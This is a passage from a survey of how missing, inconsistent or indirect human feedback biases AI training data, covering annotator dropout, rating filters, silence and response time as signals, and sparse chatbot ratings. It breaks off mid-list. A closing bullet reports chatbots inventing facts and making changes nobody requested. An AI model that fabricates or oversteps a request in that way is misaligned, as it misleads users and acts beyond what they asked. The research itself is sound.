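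The people who quit can also be the careful ones. Joe and Leif (2020), in *Data Replicada #6*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, repeated an experiment in which one group described three times when resources were scarce and the other described three things they had done in the past week. More people quit the scarcity task. Among those who stayed, 23.4% of the scarcity group wrote answers that ignored the instructions, against 11.1% of the other group. Their explanation is that an honest person who can't think of three examples gives up, while someone who only wants the fee types "good" and moves on. The careless participants also gave senseless answers to later questions, which was enough to create a difference between the groups.

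The original researchers disagreed. In their own data, poor answers were equally common in both groups, and they suggested that inventing a story about scarcity might be harder than recalling a real one. Joe also knew which group each answer came from when he classified it, although he and Leif considered the vast majority of cases unambiguous.

### Twenty departures from an annotation job

An annotation job often has only one group, so a developer can't compare dropout between groups as an experimenter can. Suppose a developer asks 100 annotators to score the harm in a violent chatbot reply from 0 to 100. Forty would score it at 80 and sixty at 40, for a mean of 56. Half of those who would score it at 80 quit before scoring it because the material distresses them. The developer receives 20 scores of 80 and 60 scores of 40, so the mean falls to 50, as the covariance formula for surveys predicts.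 As with the chatbot ratings, the developer can't tell from the remaining scores that high scores are missing.

The number of annotators may not show it either. Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik (2023) write in *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research* that Prolific automatically offers a vacated place to someone new. If the replacements come from the same population, and half of the strongly concerned ones also quit, the job will end with 100 complete sets of scores, about 25 at 80 and 75 at 40. The mean is still 50, and the dataset now appears to have no gaps.

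### Ratings without an opinion behind them

Annotators who finish the job may still give substituted answers. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on survey research to distinguish several kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. A constructed preference is a judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out in the question. It contains some information about what the person values, but it can change with the wording or the occasion.

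Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks on an annotator's consistency: repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of two options, and comparing the annotator's answers to several items about the same value. None of these would reveal that two annotators read the question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can still answer consistently.

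They applied the first check to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies during conversations. They found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same reply from the same chatbot to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as confusion about the task and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion. One annotator had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

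Ghafouri and colleagues selected these 44 cases for their large differences, so the cases illustrate types of inconsistency but are little evidence of how common it is. Some of the differences may also have had a reason, since the scores came from whole conversations and a reply that suits one conversation can be a poor fit in another. In the main text, 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical items (20%) have inconsistent scores. In an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold, 55% of 43,933 pairs do. These rates are too far apart for either to be reliable.

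The rewording check used the dataset that Li, Mire and colleagues built in *PluriHarms* (2026) to study disagreement about harm. One hundred Americans each rated 150 requests to an AI assistant from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. In 47 of 281 comparisons (16.7%), the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points.

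The effect on the average varied from pair to pair:

| Pair of requests | Scores more than 30 points apart | Mean of first wording | Mean of second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find security flaws | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Goldman Sachs | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |

Individuals were about equally erratic on the reactor and app requests. Their shifts cancelled out for the app, so a developer who needed only the average would have lost little. But most of the shifts on the reactor requests went the same way, so the average depended on the wording. One person decided which requests were equivalent, and that decision is open to question. One app request includes a statement that the researcher will not exploit the weaknesses, while the other is for "detailed steps" and has no such limit.

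### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how consistently each annotator scored requests on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator and theme, they divided the variance of the scores within the theme by the variance they would expect from a random set of the same annotator's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's scores vary as much within the theme as across random requests. When they split the annotators at the median, the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average.

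According to the abstract, filtering out high-inconsistency annotators shifts mean ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The effects in the appendix are smaller. The 13.19 points are the gap between the consistent and inconsistent halves of the annotators, so dropping one half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. To count flipped labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority verdict, using a score of 50 as the threshold for harm. Drawing only from the consistent half, instead of from everyone, changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11 (7%). The abstract's 18.6% probably comes from adding these together, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

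Even 11% matters to a developer who trains a safety filter on these labels. But removing annotators also creates missing data, and here the missing scores are lower than the remaining ones. Removing these annotators corrected the average if they were careless, but biased it if they held more permissive views.

Carelessness alone could produce the gap. Someone who drags the slider at random will average about 50, so if attentive annotators average more than that, careless ones will look permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, but this doesn't show that the removed annotators had the same views on harm as the rest, because such traits barely predict those views either. Li and colleagues found that they explained only about 2% of the variation in the harm scores, compared with 27% for features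 of the prompts.

Annotators can also score high on the inconsistency measure because they judge each request's severity instead of its topic. Suppose one annotator scores five privacy requests at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from innocent to alarming, and another scores all five at 80 because they concern privacy. The measure will tend to rank the second annotator as more consistent because their scores don't vary within the theme. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests at every level from benign to harmful, so an annotator who judged severity could easily end up in the "inconsistent" half.

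Inconsistency also varied more between themes than between annotators. In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, after accounting for traits, about half of the remaining variation in the ratio was between themes and about a ninth was between annotators. Removing annotators therefore addresses the smaller source of variation, and a developer might gain more by rewriting the questions that most people answer inconsistently.

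Repeating items word for word would be a better test of care, because the content stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 job.

Filters based on agreement carry a more obvious risk of removing people for their opinions. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common methods. Each gives every annotator a reliability score, based largely on how well their answers match other people's, and the developer removes those with the lowest scores. The tests used two datasets that still included answers from people the original researchers had classed as spammers. These were 19 of 123 annotators in a dataset of judgments about harmful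 language, and 40 of 207 in a survey of Mechanical Turk workers about their working conditions.

The methods worked best when they removed only the lowest 2% to 4% of annotators. Beyond about 5%, the average answer moved further from that of the genuine annotators, and the variety of opinions generally shrank. On the survey of workers, no method classified spammers more accurately than treating everyone as genuine. Most spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Two of the methods had trouble detecting simulated spammers who always picked the most popular option, because their answers often matched other people's. The labels for real spammers were uncertain, because they came from the original researchers' checks and not from annotators admitting to spamming.

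In the violent-reply example, the 40 annotators who would score the reply at 80 are 24 points from the mean of 56, while the other 60 are 16 points from it. If a developer discards the 20 scores furthest from the mean, all 20 will be scores of 80, and the mean will fall to 50, as it would if those annotators had quit. But the developer still has the discarded scores and can check whether they differ from the rest.

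### Answers written by AI tools

An annotator can also finish faster by handing the work to a chatbot. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes how the team behind Community Alignment, a dataset of people's preferences between AI replies, checked its annotators' work. Annotators first completed ten training tasks, which included attention tests and asked them to justify their choices in writing, and auditors graded the justifications. In later audits, the team removed annotators for repeated low-quality feedback, copying and pasting, or suspected use of AI tools to write their responses. It removed more than 350 people over the whole project, but that figure covers everyone who failed several quality or performance checks, so it is not an estimate of AI use.

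An auditor's suspicion that an annotator used a chatbot is also weak evidence, because the auditor may wrongly accuse someone whose English is unusually formal and miss someone who asks a chatbot which reply is better and then writes the justification unaided. If many annotators consult the same chatbot, their answers will probably agree, so an agreement filter would favour them over people who judged the replies themselves. The developer would then train a reward model partly on another model's preferences while believing that those preferences came from people.

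### Annotators whose judgment shifts with strain

Even an attentive annotator with stable values might choose differently after weeks of distressing work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that such shifts could bias reward models. Developers usually assume that each reply has a fixed underlying score, and that the probability of an annotator choosing reply A over reply B depends on the difference between the two scores. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let the scores depend on the annotator's state, s:

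P(A preferred to B, in state s) = σ(r(A, s) − r(B, s)),

where r is the score of a reply and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The training data then reflect an average over all the states annotators were in. Suppose rested annotators choose a warmly reassuring reply over a more measured one 40% of the time, and strained annotators 70% of the time. If a third of the choices come from strained annotators, the reassuring reply wins 50% of the time, and the reward model learns that the two replies are equally good.

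More data would help only if annotators' states varied independently around a stable preference, so that their effects tended to cancel out. But annotators working under the same conditions may shift in the same direction, and their agreement would then look like reliability.

All this is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation, and that there is less about people who rank chatbot replies. One possible link is that workers rotate between the two kinds of job. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five testable predictions, minimum effect sizes for a first audit, and a plan for a pilot study of publicly available models. The audit would look for a reply style that is emotionally intense and quick to validate, but they have not yet shown that the text features it would use are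 reliable or valid.

Finding that style in a model would not reveal its cause, because annotators also tend to prefer replies that match their own views, which could encourage validation even if they were under no strain. Following the same annotators over time would be more direct. Li and colleagues showed each person the 150 requests in a different random order, so the later requests were on average no more harmful than the earlier ones. If the records preserve that order, a steady rise or fall in scores would suggest that the annotators had changed. But the job typically took about an hour, so the scores would not show the effects of months of disturbing work.

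### Pay, shorter tasks and better instructions

Of the ways to keep people from quitting, higher pay has the best experimental support. Ritchey and colleagues randomly assigned 225 Prolific participants to two levels of pay and two sets of instructions for a roughly 30-minute job of two learning games and a survey. The table shows the share who dropped out.

| Advertised pay | Brief instructions | Added instructions |
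|---|---|---|
| $7.25 an hour | 43.8% | 36.2% |
| $14.50 an hour | 23.5% | 23.1% |

Doubling the pay multiplied the odds of finishing by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.8). The added instructions described the tasks, explained that quitting damages the research, and required people to type a promise to complete everything. Their effect was small enough to be due to chance. Zhou and Fishbach had cut dropout from about 50% to 20% with similar instructions in a five-minute survey. Ritchey and colleagues suggest the instructions may work only for short or poorly paid jobs.

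Lower dropout does not guarantee less bias. In Joe and Leif's follow-up with 2,101 people, half were warned about a tedious vowel-counting task, had to confirm that they wanted to continue, and then did the task before the main experiment. Total dropout fell sharply, but many more people still quit the scarcity task than the other one. Higher pay might likewise keep bored annotators but still lose distressed ones, or it might persuade the distressed ones to stay and skim. Ritchey and colleagues saw no sign of skimming, as better-paid participants scored slightly higher on the games, but games are unlikely to upset anyone.

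The evidence for shorter tasks is weaker. *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research* recommends shorter surveys to reduce fatigue, pilot runs to check for unequal dropout, and screening to exclude less motivated people. These suggestions are sensible, but comparisons between studies don't clearly show that longer tasks lose more people. Zhou and Fishbach's five-minute survey lost about half its participants. Li and colleagues' job took a median of 65 minutes and paid $15 an hour, and their dataset contains 100 of the 108 people they recruited for it. Those 108 had already completed a qualification task, so screening may have helped as much as pay. However, people who pass screening may judge harm differently from those who don't.

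### Letting annotators abstain, and recording who left

A "cannot judge" button lets people with no opinion say so instead of inventing one. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. That suggests many people will answer without an opinion if the form requires it. The research does not show that a reward model trained on the remaining answers would be better.

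The button lets annotators leave a visible blank instead of silently answering a different question, but the scores can still be missing not at random. If the 20 distressed annotators in the example press it instead of quitting, the mean for the violent reply is still 50, but the developer can see that 20 people declined to score that reply and still has their scores for everything else. Separate buttons for "no opinion", "I don't understand" and "I don't want to look at this" would show why annotators abstained. Hurried annotators may press whichever button is quickest, so abstaining should take about as much effort as answering.

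Recording dropout takes little effort, but many researchers neglect it. Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate (2023), in *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments*, reviewed 131 experimental articles in a leading journal and found no mention of dropout in 78. Of the 33 that reported some dropout, only three clearly analysed and accounted for it. They also provide software that plots how many people leave at each question. In an annotation job, a sharp rise in departures at one item would suggest that its content drove people away, while a steady loss across items would look more like boredom or tiredness.

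Background questions asked at the end of a study miss the people who quit. Ritchey and colleagues asked for age and sex at the end, after about a third of participants had left, so they could not say how those people differed from those who stayed. Li and colleagues asked their demographic questions during qualification, before anyone rated a request.

In the example, the developer could calculate worst-case bounds knowing only that 20 people left. The 80 scores add up to 4,000, and the missing 20 could add anything from 0 to 2,000, so the full mean lies between 40 and 60. Earlier scores could narrow that range. If the 20 had scored milder replies much as the remaining high scorers did, the developer might assume they would have given the violent reply 80 too, which restores the mean of 56. Lo and colleagues mention checking such assumptions by following up a random sample of the people who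 left. Here that would mean asking them to look again at the material that made them quit.

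## Trainers who stay silent or hesitate

A dog trainer who gives a treat for every correct response and does nothing after a wrong one signals the error by withholding the treat. People who train software agents can do the same. Their verdicts are then missing not at random (MNAR), which would bias an average of the verdicts they do give. But a learning algorithm can use the silence as evidence if it knows or can infer when its trainer tends to stay silent.

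*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) presents a model and two learning algorithms based on this idea. In the experiments, people trained a cartoon dog. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edge of a field, and the dog ran from the centre to one of the four sides. Trainers had to teach the dog to run to the side the rat had come from, and could reward it, punish it or do nothing.

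### The probability of silence

In the model, the trainer first judges whether the action was right, and misjudges it with probability ε. After an action they judge right, they stay silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise give a reward. After an action they judge wrong, they stay silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise give a punishment. A right action can therefore meet with silence in two ways. The trainer may recognise it and say nothing, or mistake it for a wrong one and say nothing. Adding the two probabilities, and doing the same for a wrong action, gives

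P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋.

Suppose the trainer misjudges one action in ten (ε = 0.1) and mainly gives rewards, withholding 10% of rewards (μ₊ = 0.1) and 90% of punishments (μ₋ = 0.9). Silence then follows a right action with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and a wrong one with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. For a trainer who mainly punishes, these two probabilities swap.

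| Trainer | μ₊ | μ₋ | Silence after a right action | Silence after a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Mainly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The difference between the two probabilities is (1 − 2ε)(μ₊ − μ₋), which is zero when μ₊ equals μ₋, so silence from a balanced trainer carries no information, however often it occurs. Silence from the trainer who mainly rewards is about 4.6 times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one. An explicit punishment is nine times as likely after a wrong action, so it is stronger evidence than one silence. Two silences after the same action are stronger evidence than one punishment, at about 21 to 1, if the trainer's errors are independent.

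### How SABL and I-SABL use silence

The first algorithm, strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), estimates the probability that each action is correct in each situation and updates it after every response or silence. Suppose a rat appears at the top, and SABL gives each of the four directions a 25% probability of being correct. The dog runs left, and the trainer does nothing. If SABL assumes the trainer mainly rewards, the probability for left falls to 7% and each of the others rises to 31%. If it assumes the trainer mainly punishes, the probability for left rises to 60%. If it assumes a balanced trainer, the probabilities don't change.

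To use SABL, a developer must supply μ₊ and μ₋, which usually nobody knows in advance. The second algorithm, inferring-SABL or I-SABL, estimates them during training. Once explicit rewards have made it fairly clear where the dog should run for some rats, I-SABL measures how often the trainer was silent after right and wrong runs for those rats. It then uses those rates to interpret the trainer's silence for the other rats. Most chatbot logs don't allow this, because nobody separately judges the unrated replies.

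For each situation, I-SABL chooses the action with the highest value of

α × (rewards − punishments) + β × (silences),

where each count covers the times the dog tried that action there. The sign of β depends on the strategy it has inferred. With the figures for the trainer who mainly rewards, α is about 2.2 and β about −1.5, so three silences count against an action roughly as much as two punishments.

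Most earlier algorithms treated feedback as a number to maximise, with +1 for a reward and −1 for a punishment. Loftin, Peng and colleagues pointed out in *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014) that a silence coded as 0 is then ambiguous. It could be a reason to keep the action, because 0 is higher than −1, or to try another, because 0 is lower than +1.

### How volunteers and paid workers trained the dog

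Loftin and colleagues classified each training session by how often the trainer responded. Reward-focused trainers responded to more than half of the right actions and fewer than half of the wrong ones, while punishment-focused trainers did the reverse. Balanced trainers responded to more than half of each, and inactive trainers responded to fewer than half of each. The table compares two studies of volunteers with three of paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, some of whom trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog.

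| Strategy | Volunteer sessions | Paid sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Balanced | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Punishment-focused | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

Recruitment probably explains much of the difference. The researchers sought some of the volunteers in online dog-training groups, where common advice is to reward good behaviour and ignore bad. The paid workers got a bonus if the agent learned well, which may have encouraged them to respond to everything. Changing the agent's appearance made no statistically significant difference.

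Both sets of figures also exclude some people. In the first study, 55 of the 126 volunteers never completed a session, and neither did 17 of the 43 in the second. For the paid workers, the researchers dropped sessions in which the agent had learned less than half the task, which may have removed some of the inactive trainers.

Silence can be informative even when a trainer is labelled balanced. Someone who ignores 5% of right actions and 45% of wrong ones counts as balanced, but with ε = 0.1 their silence is still about 4.6 times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one. They are silent less often than the trainer who mainly rewards.

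### What reading silence added

In the first volunteer study, the dog learned the complete task in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% and 19% with two algorithms that averaged numerical rewards. This is weak support for interpreting silence as feedback, though, because the researchers had set SABL to assume a balanced trainer, so it ignored silence. Its advantage must have come from how it handled explicit responses. For example, it counted only the last response to each action, which let trainers correct a mistake.

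The second study is the better test. I-SABL reached the complete task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL, which still assumed a balanced trainer. However, only 26 people completed a session. Also, 71% of the sessions were reward-focused throughout, which is close to ideal for an algorithm that learns from withheld rewards. The paid workers would probably have given it less to learn from.

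A simulation measured how misreading a trainer's silence affects an algorithm's learning speed. The learner moved around a 15-by-15 grid and had to work out which of 192 possible behaviours a simulated trainer wanted. The table gives the average number of steps this took.

| Learner | Balanced trainer | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-SABL | 44 | 69 | 76 |
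| SABL, assuming balanced | 47 | 153 | 191 |
| SABL, assuming reward-focused | 67 | 65 | Usually failed |
| SABL, assuming punishment-focused | 66 | Usually failed | 51 |

A learner that ignored silence needed more than twice as long with the two one-sided trainers, but it still learned the task. Interpreting silence as the opposite of what the trainer meant usually prevented learning, because the learner counted every unpunished mistake as a success. Inferring the trainer's strategy avoided these failures to learn and added little time when the trainer was balanced. The simulated trainers followed the same model that the algorithms assumed, so real people would be harder to learn from.

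Some trainers change strategy during a session. Of 144 sessions in the first study, 10 began as reward-focused and ended as balanced. One participant ignored mistakes throughout, but began rewarding correct responses only at random once the dog had improved. That person's silence at first indicated an error, but gradually became uninformative. I-SABL cannot represent this change because it fits one μ₊ and one μ₋ to the whole session.

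The error rate, ε, is also uncertain. Loftin and colleagues estimated it at 0.085 for the volunteers and 0.034 for one group of paid workers, but they could count mistakes only when someone responded. If people stay silent when they are unsure, their judgments in those cases are less accurate than these figures suggest.

### Twenty-six Pac-Man teachers

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Policy Shaping with Human Teachers* (2015). They asked 26 volunteers to rate recorded games of Pac-Man, in which a character eats pellets in a maze and avoids a ghost. The character paused after each move so the volunteers could press one key for a correct action or another for a bad one. On average, volunteers pressed neither key 30% of the time.

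All 26 teachers first rated two five-minute videos under open-ended instructions, which did not mention silence. The researchers then told 13 of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other 13 that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups rated the same videos again, mirrored so that they looked like new games.

A learning algorithm then played 1,000 games at a time on each of the two boards, using the ratings to favour some moves over others. It gained 500 points for winning and lost 500 for dying. The table shows its average score.

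| Source of ratings | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, open-ended instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means no mistake | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "could have done better" | 459 | 410 |

Human teachers did better than the simulated teacher, which was based on one winning strategy and penalized moves that belonged to other winning strategies. Scores fell when teachers were told that silence meant approval. Those teachers were also asked to press the "correct" key only when they were sure a move was the best one, which may have removed many useful approvals from the data.

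The 95% confidence intervals are narrow, about 1 to 2 points either way on the first board and 4 to 7 on the second. But Cederborg and colleagues calculated them from 30 learning runs per teacher, treating each run as independent. The runs relied on only 13 or 26 teachers, so results from another group could differ by more than the intervals imply.

The researchers next took the ratings from the open-ended instructions and changed only how the algorithm interpreted silence. Counting silence as approval worked best on both boards. For the teachers who had been given the opposite instruction, it also worked better than counting silence as criticism.

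The researchers were cautious about concluding that people mean silence as approval. As a check, they gave the algorithm one set of ratings that approved every move in the videos and another that condemned every move. The algorithm did significantly better with the approving set, which showed that the recorded moves were better than random. Treating silence as approval might therefore have helped because the moves were good, whatever the teachers meant by their silence.

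### Whether the two studies conflict

The Pac-Man result is compatible with silence being a sign of disapproval, because the right conclusion to draw from silence also depends on how good the actions were to begin with. Suppose 90% of the recorded moves were good, and the teachers behaved like the trainer who mainly rewards. The odds that a move was good are 9 to 1 before any rating. Silence multiplies those odds by 0.18/0.82, which gives about 2 to 1. The probability that the move was good therefore falls from 90% to about 66%, which still makes it more likely good than bad.

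The Pac-Man algorithm didn't assume that the recorded moves were mostly good. It gave every unrated move a 50% chance of being good, which one approval raised to 70% and one criticism lowered to 30%. In this example, counting silence as approval makes up for the missing assumption. It puts the move at 70%, much closer to the correct 66% than the alternatives. For an untrained dog that chooses among four directions and is right only 25% of the time, the same silence lowers the probability that it chose correctly to 7%.

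The wording of the instructions also affects what silence means. Cederborg and colleagues told the second group to stay silent when Pac-Man was "not doing very good" and to press the "bad" key only for a serious mistake. A teacher who followed this exactly would leave mediocre moves unrated and mark disastrous ones as bad, so silence would still indicate that a move was not one of the worst.

A direct test would compare how often the teachers were silent after good moves and after bad ones, since the learner's scores don't show this. Until someone runs that comparison, the result from Cederborg and colleagues supports treating silence as approval when the learner's actions are already mostly good, but not when the learner is a beginner. They also suggested interpreting silence differently for each teacher, which is close to what I-SABL does.

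### Supervisors who do not take over from a robot

Both studies are early work on small tasks. The dog faced 12 situations with four possible actions, and the Pac-Man algorithm learned on two simple boards. SABL and I-SABL first appeared a year earlier, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*. More recent research often studies people who watch a robot and take over when they want to correct it, so silence means leaving the robot alone.

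In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They took over after the robot had stopped getting closer to success or had started to move away from it. The robot's actions were about as good at those moments as when people didn't take over. This contradicts many models of when people intervene, which assume that people step in when the robot's current action is poor, so that leaving it alone implies the action is acceptable.

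Teegavarapu and colleagues modelled a supervisor's decision to take over from a robot as depending on its recent progress. Let V be an estimate of how well the robot is placed to finish the task. The supervisor has one probability of taking over if V has risen by less than a threshold δ over the last k steps, and another, generally lower, probability otherwise. Under this model, a supervisor who lets one clumsy movement pass may only be waiting to see whether the robot recovers. A long silence suggests that they are satisfied with the robot's progress, but it doesn't show that each movement was right.

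The researchers ranked six learning algorithms using this model in place of real supervisors, and the order matched the one from tests with people. Their own algorithm gives a bonus to the steps where a person took over, but none for silence, and it stops the bonus from spreading back to the steps that made the takeover necessary.

Eight people are too few to establish how supervisors behave in general, but other work also suggests that takeovers are predictable. In a user study for *MILE* (2025), people intervened about 30% to 40% of the time, and a model of their decisions outperformed a rule that always predicted no intervention.

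### Response time and strength of preference

How long people take to answer may also be informative. A slow choice between two chatbot replies does little harm when nobody urgently needs the answer, and it may mean that the annotator found the replies almost equally good. Psychologists often describe such choices with a drift-diffusion model, in which the person accumulates noisy evidence about the two replies until it reaches a threshold for one of them. The evidence drifts toward the preferred reply at a speed *v*, which represents the strength of the preference, and the threshold *a* represents the person's caution.

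*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) sets out the two formulas that link these quantities to what a developer can observe:

P(choosing the preferred reply) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av).

The first is the curve that reward models usually fit to choices. The second adds information, as the figures for a = 1 show. Time is in arbitrary units.

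| Strength of preference, v | Chooses the preferred reply | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Choices alone barely distinguish a preference of strength 2 from one of strength 4, because nearly every choice goes the same way in both cases. Decision time, however, is half as long at strength 4. If choices count as +1 for one reply and −1 for the other, their average is tanh(av). Dividing that by the mean decision time gives v/a, the strength of the preference relative to the person's caution, so an algorithm can estimate this ratio from two averages. In the 2024 paper, response times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak.

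Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the idea to training reward models. They proved that, for a simple class of reward models, error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when training uses choices alone, but only polynomially when it also uses response times. Their training method also limits the effect of errors in estimating the response times.

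Most of the supporting tests used simulated people. The 2024 paper fitted the drift-diffusion model to participants in three real datasets, then ran its algorithms on simulated versions of those participants. Sawarni and colleagues used a real image collection but generated the choices and response times from the model. These tests show that the methods work if people behave as the model describes.

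### Annotators with different preferences

Dividing the average choice by the mean response time can fail when answers come from many people. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer reply A with strength 1, and 40% prefer reply B with strength 3, all with a = 1. The average strength is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, which favours B. Yet annotators choose A about 53% of the time, and the division gives about +0.1, which also favours A.

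Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimate the average strength of annotators' preferences by weighting each choice by its response time, with quicker choices getting more weight. They proved that this weighted average approaches the true average as the data grow, even if every annotator is anonymous and answers only once. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports that choices alone are not always enough for a model to adapt to a new person from a few examples, but that adding response times solves this problem.

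Echenique and colleagues also tested their method on real response times from 98 people, who together made 13,793 choices between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) had already reported better predictions from response times in an experiment of this kind. The new method's estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the average preference, where 1 means the two point in exactly the same direction. The standard method levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Both estimates were close to the average preference, so the practical gain was small. Choosing between two sums of money also takes much less reading than comparing two chatbot replies.

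The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold a, but Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators and over time. Fatigue would be a particular problem. Suppose a tired annotator with a preference of strength 1 halves their caution from 1 to 0.5. They now choose their preferred reply 73% of the time instead of 88%, and take less than a third as long. An algorithm that still assumes a = 1 would estimate their preference as twice as strong as it is. A reflexive tap from an annotator who wants to finish would also get a very large weight.

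### Response times from real annotators

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that depends less on the drift-diffusion model. It compares response times only within a group, such as one annotator's answers, so an annotator who is always slow doesn't appear to have weak preferences about everything. It also uses only the order of the times. If an annotator chose A over B in two seconds and C over D in five, the reward model learns to put a larger gap between A and B than between C and D. In simulations, the method matched standard training with 61% to 83% as much data.

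Response times did not help when Kaufmann and colleagues tried the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot replies. The workers had also stated how strong each preference was, rated the replies on several qualities and justified their choices. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this extra work lengthened the recorded times and hid any link with strength of preference. Future datasets could avoid this by recording when each choice was made, before asking for an explanation. Reading time would still be a problem, because long replies take longer to judge even when the preference is clear.

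Agreement between annotators was a better signal of preference strength. Each comparison in MultiPref had four annotations, and using their agreement to measure strength raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. Using the strength that annotators reported themselves raised it by 0.6 points, which could have been chance. Agreement costs more to collect than a time stamp because several people have to judge the same pair of replies.

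## Chatbot users who rarely rate a reply

Paid annotators and volunteer trainers have agreed to give feedback, but chatbot users want to get something done, and they leave nearly all replies unrated. Developers still train on the few ratings they get, so they have to decide how to interpret the missing ones.

### How few replies get a rating

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used Cider Chat, a coding assistant inside Google. The developers could give every reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but rated only about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The sample left out anyone who had made ten or fewer requests, so these were fairly regular users.

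Users of Meta AI can hold a finger on a message to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. Morandi and Viswanathan put the usual feedback rate for deployed chatbots at 0.5% to 5%.

Users also give feedback in their next message, but the measured rate depends on what counts as feedback. One analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations found feedback in 3.89% of them. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT models, and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward. They counted rephrasing a request or asking for more detail as negative feedback. All 34 conversations also had at least two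 user messages, so the sample excluded people who left without responding to the first reply.

### Why users do not give feedback

In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot's reply disappoints them. Eleven were experienced users who relied on chatbots for tasks such as coding and research. They often reworded the request, started a new chat, switched to another chatbot or finished the work themselves. The other five had little experience with such tasks, and four of them did not know they could give feedback.

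Sharma and colleagues describe four barriers to good feedback, each with a fault on the chatbot's side and a response on the user's:

- The chatbot loses track of the goal, and the user gives up restating it.
- It invents facts, and the user stops checking them.
- It fails to ask what an unclear request means, and the user can't put the problem into words.
- It leaves out things the user wanted or makes changes nobody requested, and the user replies with little more than "try again".

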